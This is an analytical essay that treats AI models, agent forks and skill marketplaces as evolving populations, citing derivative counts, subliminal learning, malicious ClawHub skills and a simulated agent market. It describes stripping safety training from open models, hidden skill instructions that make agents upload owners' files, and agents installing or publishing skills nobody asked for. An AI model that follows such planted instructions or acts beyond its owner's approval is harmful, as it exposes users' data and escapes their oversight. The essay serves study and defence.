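Fine-tunes also typically list only one or a few languages, whereas base models often list many, and the changes are overwhelmingly towards English. More than three quarters of the models that state any language include English, and Chinese comes next with 4.4%. On average, the parent's model card is about twice as long as the child's, a difference of some 5,000 characters, and about 30% of derivatives have a card containing some version of the phrase "automatically generated".

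A model's task label changes more often than its licence, and 23% of children have a different task label from their parent. Translation models tend to come before general text generators in a line of descent, and classifiers tend to come later still. Laufer and colleagues hypothesise that this order may follow the stages of training a model.

These findings come from the models' descriptions. The study did not run the models or compare their weights. An uploader can replace "gemma" with "mit" in a text file without changing the model, and someone could train a model to approve every refund and upload it with its parent's metadata unchanged. The trees also depend on uploaders declaring a parent, although researchers can recover some undeclared ones. Some models that a biologist would probably group together appear in separate trees. Qwen's 0.5-billion and 1.8-billion-weight models, for example,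 count as unrelated because Alibaba published each as a base.

### How many derivatives each base has

Hugging Face's August 2026 report counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's, according to a passage quoted by Constellation Research. The Qwen count was 2.6 times Meta's total, which implies around 58,000 derivatives for Meta, and 4.7 times the count for Meta's Llama models alone, which implies around 32,000. People added between 180 and 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year.

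Other counts of Qwen's derivatives vary widely. Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* reports that Hugging Face, in its March analysis, counted more than 113,000 models with Qwen as their base and more than 200,000 repositories tagged with its name. At 200 new derivatives a day, going from 113,000 to the August figure would take more than six months, so the March analysis probably uses data from around the turn of the year. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives in a press statement that Fortune (2026) quotes. The company may be counting everything with Qwen in its tags, or copies on other hubs. The count of models that declare Qwen as their base is better for tracing descent, though it leaves out any derivative whose maker didn't name the parent.

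Not every derivative is a new kind of model. Most of the 28,531 compressed GGUF conversions of Qwen models should behave much like the model they came from. If all these conversions declare their parent, they would make up about 19% of the August total. The AI Wire reports that the number of repositories using the GGUF format grew by 464% in seven months, compared with 16% for those using the standard software library.

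Lineages also cross company and national borders. Most American releases above 100 billion weights in 2026 were built on Chinese models, according to The AI Wire. A model sold under an American company's name may therefore have inherited abilities and gaps from a Chinese laboratory's model.

### Abilities, flaws and safety training

Tamura and colleagues offer more direct evidence that such abilities pass down a lineage, because they used test results. They took 2,934 models from a public leaderboard and about 21,000 questions from six benchmarks, covering areas such as mathematics, science and following instructions. They then tried to predict which questions a given model would get right.

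A standard way to do this gives every model a short list of numbers, m, standing for its strengths, and fits these lists to the results already known. Tamura and colleagues added a penalty for every pair of models u and v where one derives from the other:

½ ‖m_u − m_v‖²

The penalty makes the lists of parent and child more similar, so a parent's results help to predict its child's. Adding it raised the correlation between predicted and actual performance by up to 7 to 10 percentage points, which would not be expected if ancestry were unrelated to performance. For a new derivative, results on as few as ten questions brought the predictions close to those for fully tested models.

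Some of that gain may come from related models usually sharing a size and a design, which the standard method does not take into account. The evidence also covers only exam questions. Leaderboard scores don't show whether a model's willingness to lie or to spend a customer's money is more or less heritable than its mathematical ability.

Flaws should be inherited much as strengths are. Each result in the data is either right or wrong, so predicting a child model's results from its parent's means predicting its errors as well as its successes. Inheritance of flaws is also likely because fine-tuning adjusts the weights to fit the new examples, and training on refund conversations does little to correct a base model's error about Peruvian tax law. The error may persist through generations of models without anyone asking a question that would expose it.

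Models learn safe behaviour through training too. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, and those refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else, which any later owner can change. A derivative therefore keeps its parent's safeguards only until someone removes them, deliberately or by accident. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that people could strip the safeguards from Meta and Google models within minutes. The maker of a tool for doing so told the newspaper that models modified with it had been downloaded 13 million times (The Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, 2026).

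Later copies can also inherit the loss of safeguards. If somebody quantizes a model that no longer refuses anything, the smaller copy won't refuse either, and merging it with another model can weaken the safeguards that came from that model. A later developer can train refusals back in, but only if they know the refusals are missing, which sparse documentation makes less likely.

### Subliminal learning

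The traits discussed so far are inherited through the weights, or through training examples that visibly show them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a stranger route called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) sets out the design. The experimenters give a language model, the teacher, an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats", then have it do an unrelated task, such as continuing a sequence of numbers like 845, 778, 982. The resulting data contain no mention of cats. The experimenters then train a student, which starts from the same base model, on those numbers.

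Afterwards, the student sometimes shows the same obsession. When asked for its favourite animal, it may answer "cat", or something more effusive like "Purrfect!". Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-class models through OpenAI's API. They also showed it in the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and Schrodi and colleagues later showed it in Google's open-weight Gemma-3-4B-it.

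A short calculation suggests why a shared base would matter. Suppose that a small change Δ to the student's starting weights would have the same effect as the teacher's instruction. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a matrix of how much each output changes with each weight. One small step of training towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The dot product of this change with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative, so the step doesn't move the student's weights in a direction opposed to Δ.

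So the step never moves the student away from the teacher's trait, whatever the input was about, but it may move the student only slightly towards it. The calculation covers a single step and assumes that the student is trained on the teacher's exact probabilities, whereas in the experiments it was trained only on the numbers the teacher wrote. The calculation also requires the same change Δ to have the same effect in both models, so it gives no reason to expect any transfer to a student with a different base.

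Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, the usual name for adapters of the form W + BA. The calculation above describes ordinary fine-tuning, so if the effect requires adapters, a shared base can't be the whole explanation. The paper concentrates on open-weight models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its API fine-tunes models. This also makes the paper's explanation harder to check on the OpenAI models where the effect was reliable.

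Even if the effect is limited to adapters, it would still matter, because many people use them and many train on text written by another model. A developer who searched the number sequences for mentions of cats would find none to remove. The teacher and student started with identical weights, and the teacher's preference for cats came only from its instructions. After training, the preference was in the student's weights, so every later copy would inherit it.

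### Hard cases for heredity

Whether a derivative passes Godfrey-Smith's test for heredity, which asks only for more resemblance than chance would give, depends on what one compares.

A four-bit quantization of a model is meant to give similar answers to the original, and usually does, even though the two files share hardly any stored values. Heredity therefore has to mean resemblance in behaviour here, and a copy can inherit some traits but not others. For example, a model quantized to one bit per weight might still write fluent English but lose its ability to do arithmetic.

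Distilling a rival's model through its API passes behaviour from one model to another without copying any weights. *llmfit benchmarks*, a public table of test runs, lists a model named Qwen3.5-9B-Claude-4.6-Opus-Reasoning-Distilled-GGUF and gives its base as Qwen3.5-9B. If the name is accurate, somebody trained a 9-billion-weight Qwen model on reasoning written by Anthropic's Claude and then compressed the result. A family tree built from declared bases would show only Qwen as the parent.

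Under the three conditions, this model has one parent for most of its traits and another for its style of reasoning. People similarly get their genes from their parents and their accent from the children they played with, and biologists treat the accent as inherited too, through culture. It therefore seems reasonable to count a teacher as a parent, as long as the resemblance comes from the teaching. Counting teachers makes lineages much harder to trace. It also means that some models whose weights were never released have unacknowledged descendants, which is part of why distillation has become a political dispute.

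Copies with identical weights can still behave very differently as deployed agents if their system prompts differ. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a scaffold sends with every request. For example, two shops might run the same refund model, with one instructing it to refuse refunds after 14 days and the other instructing it to do whatever keeps customers happy.

That difference is inherited only if it travels with the copy. If the generous prompt is part of the package on the marketplace, everyone who forks the package gets it, and it is as heritable as the weights. If the shop owner typed it into her own settings after installing, someone who copies the listing does not inherit it. The difference can still become heritable if she publishes her configuration, or if another developer trains a student model on her agent's replies.

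### Directed variation

Biologists call a mutation random when it doesn't arise because it would be useful. A bacterium exposed to an antibiotic doesn't get more resistance mutations because it needs them. Nearly all variation in models, however, arises because someone expects it to be useful. The refund developer wants better replies to customers, so she chooses conversations that contain such replies and runs a program that calculates which way to move every weight. She keeps the best of her twenty adapters and discards the other nineteen before anyone else can see them.

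The licence data are consistent with this. Laufer and colleagues say that if licence changes were random, an ordering would account for no more than about half the observed directions. That baseline is too low, because they searched for the best-fitting ordering, but this hardly affects the conclusion. If both directions were equally likely for each change, the chance that any ordering of the 20 licences would fit 132 of the 140 directions would be less than one in a billion.

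They also suggest that models are evolving in response to environmental pressures. Their counts can't establish this, because they compare every child with its parent, including children that nobody downloaded. A drift towards Apache 2.0 shows what uploaders tend to produce. Showing selection would require a separate measurement of whether derivatives with that licence leave more descendants than the rest.

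Directed variation can make adaptation much faster. In Spiegelman's experiments, a resistant RNA molecule could arise only through a copying error, and most errors were presumably useless. A developer who notices that shops want refunds handled in Portuguese can build an adapter in an afternoon, and ten others may do the same that week. A population of models can therefore respond to demand with few failures and without many generations of selection.

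The maker's purpose gives the variation a direction, but only in the traits the maker was trying to change. The developer who trained her model on polite refund conversations did not intend to make it more willing to pay doubtful claims, but if the old staff usually paid them, her examples include that habit too. Subliminal learning, where it occurs, is a more extreme case. These side effects are close to random with respect to her aims, and copying preserves them as faithfully as the improvements she wanted. She will not find them before publishing if she tests the model only on refund conversations and scores only tone and accuracy.

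## Public code and agent marketplaces as sources of parts

The refund developer's agent can read courier tracking pages because she added a skill someone else wrote. A family tree of models or forks would not show this ability's origin, because it came from neither her base model nor the project she forked. The same skill may be in agents that share no ancestor with hers.

### Three routes for one new function

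Suppose a courier company redesigns its tracking page, which breaks every program that reads the old one. A programmer writes twenty lines of code to read the new page. How widely the code spreads depends on where she puts it.

She could publish them as a package in a registry, a public store of code libraries with names and numbered versions. The largest registry for JavaScript is npm. A project that uses an npm library usually lists the library's name and the accepted versions instead of including a copy of the code. The accepted versions often include any later version labelled compatible. When somebody rebuilds the project, a program called a package manager fetches the newest accepted version, then any libraries it needs, and so on. If 40 libraries use the parcel package and 50 different projects use each of those, the new function can reach 2,000 projects whose owners may never have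 heard of it. Many projects also keep a lockfile, a list of exact versions, which delays the change until someone updates the list.

She could instead add the function to a public agent project. Everyone who forks the project afterwards gets it, but people with older forks have to merge the change, which gets harder the more they have edited the same files. After enough editing, it may be easier to copy the twenty lines by hand. A function shared this way stays mostly within one family of projects.

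The third option is a skill catalogue. A skill is typically a folder with a main file, SKILL.md, that gives a name and a description and explains in plain language how to do a task. The folder can also hold scripts. An agent loads the explanation into its model's context and follows it. A Python agent running Qwen and a Rust agent calling Claude through a paid API could both use the courier skill if their scaffolds can load the file and run the script. The npm package is mainly useful to JavaScript projects, and the change to the agent project is useful only to that project's forks.

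### The comparison with bacteria

Bacteria inherit genes from their parent cell, but they can also acquire genes from unrelated cells, which biologists call horizontal gene transfer. Some bacteria absorb loose DNA, and viruses carry genes between others. Many pass on plasmids, small rings of DNA, through direct contact. Antibiotic resistance can therefore appear in a species that never evolved it. Similarly, an agent that installs the courier skill gains one ability and otherwise stays the same, so reconstructing its ancestry from that ability alone would produce the wrong family tree.

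Unlike a gene that a bacterium has acquired from a donor, a software package usually stays linked to its source after a project adopts it. In 2016 a programmer withdrew left-pad, an eleven-line npm package, and builds failed in many projects that depended on it, mostly through other packages. Repairs and sabotage can both reach every user through the same link.

Bacteria also take up DNA without any description of what its genes do. Much of it is useless or harmful to them, and selection removes the cells that do worse because of it. A developer installs the courier skill because its description matches her problem, so far fewer useless transfers happen, as long as the description is true. Many plasmids also carry genes for their own transfer, but the courier skill has no equivalent, so somebody or something has to install it each time.

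### OpenClaw's forks and rewrites

OpenClaw is an open agent project that connects a language model to its user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot. According to *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a paper that classifies agent platforms, it took its present name on 29 January 2026 and gained 60,000 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, in four days. *ASTELD* cites another source's count of over 50 forks, rewrites and "inspired-by" projects within three months of that surge, and names eleven in its own table.

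Most of the well-known early derivatives weren't forks in the sense of edited copies. Their makers wrote new programs that do much the same job. The figures for the four most popular are from late April 2026:

| Project | Language | Created | Stars | GitHub forks | Forks per star |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanobot | Python | 1 February | 37,400 | 6,500 | 0.17 |
| ZeroClaw | Rust | 13 February | 30,600 | 4,500 | 0.15 |
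| PicoClaw | Go | 4 February | 28,500 | 4,100 | 0.14 |
| NanoClaw | TypeScript | 31 January | 28,000 | 12,600 | 0.45 |

A true fork inherits every line of the original, including its default settings and its mistakes. One of OpenClaw's early security holes allowed a malicious website to hijack a connection to the agent. Anyone who forked the code before the repair had the same hole until they merged the repair. A rewrite in Rust probably wouldn't contain that mistake, but it could contain new ones, and OpenClaw's repairs wouldn't apply to it.

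Rewrites of OpenClaw inherit its design, in which an agent has access to private files, reads material from strangers and can act on outside services. Li and colleagues explain that this combination allows an instruction hidden in a web page to make the agent send its owner's data to an attacker. Changing the programming language does not remove this risk, but some derivatives address it. TrustClaw, for example, runs actions in a sandbox, closed off from the rest of the computer.

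Descent is also harder to prove for a rewrite than for a fork, where the shared code and edit history would usually show it. EvoMap, which makes the agent-improvement tool Evolver, alleges that another project released a strikingly similar design in March 2026 without credit. In *Evolver* (2026), EvoMap gives this as the reason future versions will no longer be fully open source. Two teams working on the same problem could also have arrived at similar designs independently.

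NanoClaw may have so many forks because it is short. Li and colleagues give its length as 700 lines, which is short enough for a user to fork it and edit the code instead of adjusting settings. But making a fork on GitHub takes one click, and many people never change theirs, so all 27,700 forks in the table are copies, but an unknown number are variants.

According to Li and colleagues, every derivative of OpenClaw still relies on a marketplace for its tools. This suggests that projects with no code in common can keep drawing parts from the same pool, though some skills may not work in every rewrite.

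### How two marketplaces work

That pool is mainly ClawHub, OpenClaw's own catalogue of skills. It held 2,857 when a security company audited it around the start of February 2026, and more than 40,000 by April. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, November 2026) collected 85,130. Another site, SkillsMP, indexes over four million skill files and doesn't scan them for malicious content.

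EvoMap runs a smaller exchange where agents trade skills as well as "Genes" and "Capsules", which are compact records of strategies that worked before. Evolver reads an agent's logs, picks a Gene that fits the errors it finds and writes a prompt for the agent's next attempt. The table compares the two exchanges, using information mostly from their operators' own pages.

| | ClawHub | EvoMap |
|---|---|---|
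| Who can publish | Anyone whose GitHub account is old enough | Anyone who registers a node, meaning a running copy of Evolver |
| How entries stand out | Downloads, stars, recent updates, "trending" | Validation by other nodes, reputation, leaderboards |
| Payment | Free | Some assets are for purchase; nodes earn credits by validating |
| Updates | An update command fetches the newest version | A Gene from outside never overwrites a local one with the same ID |
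| Approval by a person | Depends on how the owner has set up the agent | Needed to adopt an outside Gene, but not to validate one |

On ClawHub, a publisher can't change a version after release, only add a new one. OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works* says that an installed skill keeps a record of its source, so that later updates find the same listing. By default, OpenClaw's *HTTP API* lists the most recently updated skills first, so a publisher could move up the list just by releasing often.

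Users can report a harmful listing, and moderators can hide it or ban the account. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* also describes a daily check of publishers for signs of abuse, which can lead to a warning and then an automatic penalty. ClawHub doesn't repair other people's skills. Hiding a listing prevents new installs but leaves existing copies in place, as with released weights.

An agent can install skills for a user. The listing for Zack's *Publish To ClawHub*, for example, gives users a prompt to paste into OpenClaw, and the agent then fetches the skill and helps set it up. An agent can also publish skills if it has access to a command-line tool and a login token. Under the written instructions in one publishing skill on ClawHub, agents should publish only when the user explicitly asks, but the token works even if an agent ignores this rule. If the site refuses an upload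 because of its hourly limit, the agent should queue it and try again later without waiting for a reminder.

EvoMap automates more of the exchange. While Evolver runs continuously, it contacts the hub every six minutes and receives a list of available tasks. It accepts tasks only if its owner has turned on two settings, but validation is on by default for every connected copy. Evolver fetches up to two proposals at a time, uses a sandbox to run the tests their authors supplied, and reports the results. So agents already check one another's contributions without a person requesting each check. An operator must still explicitly confirm before Evolver adopts a Gene from outside.

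### Harmful skills

In late January 2026, Koi Security began auditing ClawHub and found that 341 of its 2,857 skills, or 12%, were malicious. It named the campaign behind them ClawHavoc. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) gives a later count of 824 malicious skills, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that another security firm had attributed at least 1,184 to twelve accounts by 5 February. One account had published 677 of those. The attackers gave their skills names similar to popular ones and inflated their download counts and ratings. Publishing a skill required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old.

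Estimates of how common malicious skills are differ enormously. *SoK* (2026), a review of agent skills, puts the rate on ClawHub at 36.8%, while Liu and colleagues confirmed only 157 of 98,380 public skills as malicious, or 0.16%. Part of the difference must come from timing and sampling, because ClawHavoc flooded one small catalogue within days. Definitions also matter. An earlier audit by Liu's group, which *SkillProbe* (2026) summarizes, found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills, but a vulnerability may be a careless mistake rather than a sign of malice. The 36.8% is much closer to the share that automatic scanners flag than to any count that people checked by hand.

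Even careful labels can be wrong. Yang and colleagues re-examined Liu's 157 skills and confirmed only 95 as malicious, judging 34 benign and the other 28 risky or suspicious. Counts can also be too high because they include copies. The 76 malicious ClawHub skills confirmed by hand in *Technical Report* (2026) include some that attackers had republished under new names or accounts. That count is also too low in another respect, because the team didn't have time to review everything its scanner had flagged.

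Marketplaces rely on automatic scanners because they can't read every upload. Nvidia's skillspector, one of the scanners on ClawHub, recommends against installing 45.8% of the skills it has analysed. Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on skills already labelled malicious or benign (1,477 by the totals in their dataset table, but 1,147 in their abstract). The best overall was skill-vetter, which no marketplace in the study used. It uses a language model to read the files and judge whether the permissions suit the stated purpose. It missed 7.0% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of benign ones.

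Even at those error rates, most of skill-vetter's warnings would be false if malicious skills were rare. If 0.16% of ClawHub's 85,130 skills were malicious, skill-vetter would catch 126 of the roughly 136 malicious skills but also flag about 5,350 harmless ones, so only one warning in 43 would be correct. A user who has seen forty false alarms will probably ignore the next warning. If 12% of skills were malicious, as in Koi's audit, two warnings in three would be correct.

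Scanners raise many false alarms because legitimate skills also do sensitive things. A refund skill has to use payment credentials, and a scanner that treats any use of credentials as theft will flag it. Scanners also sometimes detected a malicious instruction but rated it too mild to block.

### Copies under other names

Catalogues record versions of a listing, but generally not whether someone copied it from another one. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, tried to recover these links from the text. They downloaded 155,547 skills from SkillsMP and kept the 137,470 that had enough content to compare. For each pair they measured the similarity of the metadata (s_y), the prose (s_n) and the code (s_c), and estimated the probability that the two were versions of the same skill:

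P = σ(w·x + b)

The eight numbers in the list x are the three similarities, their pairwise products (s_y·s_n, s_n·s_c and s_y·s_c), one comparison of the whole text and one of the layout. The weights w and the constant b come from fitting the formula to 300 labelled pairs, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The products matter when someone has reorganised a skill. In one case, an author moved all 26 blocks of code into separate files, which left a metadata similarity of about 0.95, a prose similarity of about 0.60 and no code to compare. Neither similarity is strong evidence by itself, but both are unlikely to be high by coincidence.

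Zhu and colleagues found that 14.6% of the skills were exact duplicates and that 66.8% had at least one near-copy. In 95.3% of the matching pairs, the two skills had different authors. Some accounts republish other people's skills in bulk, but 56.1% of skills still had a near-copy after the researchers excluded the ten largest accounts.

The 66.8% figure is less reliable than it appears. The formula scored about 5 billion pairs and reported 1.06 million matches. If it wrongly matched one unrelated pair in 10,000, about 500,000 matches would be false, nearly half the total, and a test with 150 unrelated pairs is far too small to rule this out. The largest cluster contains 61,651 linked skills, 45% of the collection, and they can't all be versions of one skill. They most likely form chains in which each skill resembles the next but distant ones may have little in common. The 14.6% figure for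 exact duplicates is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the formula. Similarity also can't show who copied whom, or whether two authors wrote similar text independently.

The method does give a closer view of ClawHavoc, where the researchers identified 22 skills that installed the same password-stealing program. Most near-copies of these skills shared the useful part but lacked the malware. Only three of the links between a skill and its near-copy preserved it. The attackers had probably taken working skills and added the malware, much as a virus can leave its DNA in a bacterium that otherwise functions normally.

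### A self-spreading program on npm

In September 2025 a self-replicating malicious program known as Shai-Hulud spread through npm. It searched each infected developer's computer for login credentials and used any npm credentials it found to add itself to other packages, which it published as new versions under the developer's name. Anyone who installed one of those versions could then spread it further. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that over 500 packages were compromised. *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025), a notice of the same date from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, reports over 180, probably from an earlier count.

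Shai-Hulud spread through npm without any AI model. Like a plasmid, it carried the means of its own transfer, so nobody had to decide to make each copy. It still needed npm's publishing system, developers' accounts and people to keep installing updates. Nothing in CISA's account suggests that it rewrote its own code, so any improvement would have had to come from the people behind it.

CISA advised developers to replace their credentials, use login methods that resist phishing and pin their packages to versions released before 16 September. Pinning blocks the automatic updates through which the program spread, but it also blocks later fixes, including security fixes, until somebody changes the version by hand.

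### When the user of the library is an agent

A sceptic could say that a skill is just another kind of library, and that programmers have built on strangers' code for decades. Much of this is right. ClawHavoc's skills stole passwords with ordinary malware, and the npm case needed no agents. Fixed versions, narrow permissions and checks on publishers help against both. If a shop owner reads the courier skill and installs it herself, it spreads through a familiar kind of software reuse.

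One difference is that the part can cause harm without containing any code. Yang and colleagues give the example of a skill for summarising spreadsheets whose last step tells the agent to upload the file to an outside address, supposedly for validation. In a conventional program that sentence would be documentation and have no effect, but an agent may carry it out using whatever access its owner has given it. A scanner that examines only code will not detect the problem.

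Another difference is who decides to install the part. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes OpenClaw and similar agents as able to extend themselves, either by installing skills from a marketplace or by changing their own code. OpenClaw is designed for the user to approve each action, but according to Li and colleagues most users choose "allow always". That one choice then covers every later install. Package managers also fetch code that nobody has read, but they work from a list written by a programmer, whereas an agent can add a name to the list because a description seemed to fit.

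Agents may also make the same mistakes. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, discuss agents that shop on people's behalf. In a large market, these agents' errors do little damage to prices if they are independent and average out to zero, but they can distort prices if the agents share a bias or somebody manipulates them. The same reasoning applies to skills, because one misleading sentence in a listing might fool all the agents that run the same model, whereas shop owners would misjudge the listing in different ways.

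Agents could contribute parts as well as use them. *SoK* describes a possible case in which an agent that writes its own skills uses a malicious one as a template and reproduces the harmful part in everything it writes afterwards. The review calls this a latent risk and doesn't report that it has happened. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) cites work on Moltbook, a site for agents, where OpenClaw-style agents exchange tutorials and practical knowledge. Together with EvoMap's automatic validation, this is reasonable evidence that agents take part in these exchanges, but it gives little indication of how often they install or publish something no person asked for.

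Download figures are not enough to answer that question. Suppose the courier redesigns its page, and a refund agent set to "allow always" finds a replacement skill on ClawHub and installs it. The shop owner may notice only that tracking works again. ClawHub's public counts of downloads, installs and stars would look the same if she had chosen the skill herself.

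## What decides which variants spread

An install count shows how far an agent has spread but not why. Suppose a refund agent that pays without asking has four times as many installs as an otherwise identical agent that waits for approval. The reason may be that shop owners dislike approving payments. But the agent that pays without asking may have reached the marketplace a month earlier, or a popular newsletter may have happened to mention it. Or developers may routinely delete the approval step when they fork an agent, so that most available agents lack one. Only the first explanation, the shop owners' dislike, would be selection against the approval step.

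### Selection, drift and mutation bias

*Constructive neutral evolution*, a paper on evolutionary theory, describes evolution as a dual process in which new variants arise and then leave different numbers of descendants. Selection means that some variants tend to leave more descendants because of their traits, while drift means that some leave more by chance. Mutation bias acts earlier and means that some kinds of variant arise more often than others.

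The geneticist George Price wrote an equation for how a trait's average changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·δ)/w̄

Here z is a parent's value for the trait, w is the number of copies the parent leaves, and δ is the average difference in z between those copies and the parent. A bar marks an average, and E means the average over all parents. The covariance, cov(w, z), is positive when parents with a high z leave more copies.

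For example, four listings of the refund agent have different limits on what they pay without approval. The limit is $0 in two listings and $50 in the other two, so the average is $25. Developers fork each $0 listing once and each $50 listing three times. If they change nothing, six of the eight forks have the $50 limit and the average rises to $37.50. The covariance term accounts for this $12.50 rise. If every developer instead raises the limit by $10 in their fork, the average becomes $47.50. The extra $10 is the other term, E(w·δ)/w̄, and it would appear even if all four listings were forked equally often.

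The covariance term doesn't distinguish selection from luck. It is $12.50 whether developers wanted a higher limit or the two $50 listings happened to be near the top of a page that day. Biologists separate the two by starting many identical populations and checking whether they change in the same direction, but researchers can't rerun the history of Hugging Face.

Luck can also have large effects in a marketplace, because popularity attracts more users. If two identical listings start with one install each, and every new user picks one with a probability equal to its current share of installs, every long-run split of the market is equally likely. There is therefore a 50% chance that one listing ends up with more than three quarters of the installs, although neither is better.

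Mutation bias deserves more weight here than biologists traditionally gave it. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* explains that in the classic theory a population already holds abundant variation, so evolution mostly changes how common the existing types are. But if adaptation has to wait for new mutations, it matters which ones arise. Agents seem closer to the second case, since shops can't choose a refund agent with a fraud check until somebody builds one. The drift in licences on Hugging Face may be another example.

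### Who selects

Developers select among variants in private before anyone else does. The developer of the refund agent chose among her own adapters and picked one base model over thousands of others. Later developers may fork her agent without reconsidering the base model, so her choice also affects what they can build on.

Benchmark rankings influence many of these choices. A developer who sorts models by their score on a coding test selects for whatever raises that score. A trait that the test doesn't measure can still spread if it tends to accompany a high score.

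A shop owner who buys an agent knows its monthly bill and hears from customers who have waited too long. She is less likely to notice that the agent pays doubtful claims, because the people who receive the money don't complain. Installing the agent creates a new variant only if somebody changes the copy, so an agent could be very popular with shops and leave no modified descendants.

Hubs and marketplaces decide which listings people see first. ClawHub's default order favours skills with frequent releases. Software can also choose between models directly. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) describes routers, programs that send each question to one of several models and learn from the cost, speed and accuracy of earlier answers. A model that does badly on its first hundred questions may get few more with which to improve its record.

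### A market of twenty agents

To separate selection from luck and mutation bias, researchers need a population they can restart. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes one made up of twenty agents that answered arithmetic questions. All ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

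Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token of output cost 1. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the population. To replace it, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and instructed Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The new agent inherited only the prompt.

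The payments put the first generation under heavy pressure. In the accuracy market, an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even, and one that was always wrong went bankrupt in the third round. In the token market, an agent broke even at 100 tokens. The average first-generation agent used 309, and at that rate it would go bankrupt in the fifth round.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral condition with no payments. In each round, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. The researchers ran each of the three conditions ten times, and the table gives the averages.

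| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left, of 20 | Largest lineage's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

Late agents in the accuracy market had prompts with instructions such as "Double-check your calculations", while those in the token market had "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". The agents could not have planned this difference, because neither they nor the model that rewrote their prompts received any information about payments or results, and the agents had no memory of earlier rounds.

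In the neutral condition, the population changed a lot without selection. Random removal alone caused drift, cutting twenty founding lineages to fewer than seven. Accuracy also rose by 29 percentage points, although accurate agents had no advantage. This is probably because language models tend to elaborate a short prompt when asked to vary it, and prompts that ask for careful work produce better arithmetic.

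The control's rise in accuracy was not statistically significant. Its p-value was 0.039, but Pilgrim and colleagues adjusted it to 0.117 because they had run twelve tests, and about one test in twenty will pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance when there is no real effect. With only ten runs, the lack of significance is weak evidence against mutation bias, which Pilgrim and colleagues say they can't rule out.

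Each market should therefore be compared with the control at the end of the experiment. The accuracy market finished at 94% against the control's 67%, a significant difference. Accuracy in that market had risen from 37%, and the control suggests that rewriting could account for about half of the rise. The control probably overstates the contribution of rewriting, because it replaced two agents a round while the accuracy market replaced an average of 0.74, so the control's prompts were rewritten more often. In the token market, accuracy finished 57 points below the control, so selection there outweighed any tendency of rewriting to make agents more thorough.

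The evidence that selection caused the accuracy market's higher token use is weaker, because its 443 tokens were not significantly more than the control's 383.

The experiment used only one model and one kind of problem, and the experimenters adjusted the rewriting instruction, population size and number of rounds in a pilot. They also wrote the payment rules and the rule that the top five reproduce, so the setup resembles a breeding programme that uses prices. No customer in the token market checks the answers, whereas a real accounting firm would soon stop paying for arithmetic that was wrong nine times in ten. Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that in some fields people can't verify the work or don't bother to. Refunds may be one of those fields, because an agent that pays every claim produces few complaints.

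### Correlated response

Accuracy fell in the token market even though nobody paid for wrong answers. The market removed agents that wrote a lot, and agents that wrote less also tended to get the arithmetic wrong. Biologists call such a side effect a correlated response. For example, a farmer who breeds only from the largest hens will also get larger eggs if some of the same genes affect both body size and egg size.

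Plant and animal breeders predict these effects with the multivariate breeder's equation, which *Linking quantitative genetics with community-level performance* gives as:

Δz̄ = Gβ

The left side lists the change in each trait's average over one generation. β is the selection gradient, a list with one number per trait. Each number is the slope of relative reproductive success on that trait when the other traits stay the same. G is a table of heritable variation. Its diagonal holds the variance of each trait, and the other entries hold the covariances between pairs of traits. For tokens (t) and accuracy (a), the equation becomes:

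Δt̄ = G_tt β_t + G_ta β_a

Δā = G_at β_t + G_aa β_a

In the token market, two agents that use the same number of tokens earn the same amount, however many answers they get right. The gradient on accuracy, β_a, is therefore zero, so the term G_aa β_a disappears, leaving Δā = G_at β_t. Token use lowers an agent's profit, so β_t is negative. The covariance G_at is positive because agents that write out more of their working are more accurate. The product is negative, so mean accuracy falls.

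An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the standard deviation is 100 for token use and 30 percentage points for accuracy, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Then the variance in token use, G_tt, is 100² = 10,000, and its covariance with accuracy, G_at, is 0.8 × 100 × 30 = 2,400. If each extra token lowers an agent's relative reproductive success by 0.002, then in one generation token use falls by 10,000 × 0.002 = 20 and accuracy falls by 2,400 × 0.002 = 4.8 points. At that rate, accuracy would fall by nearly 29 points in six generations.

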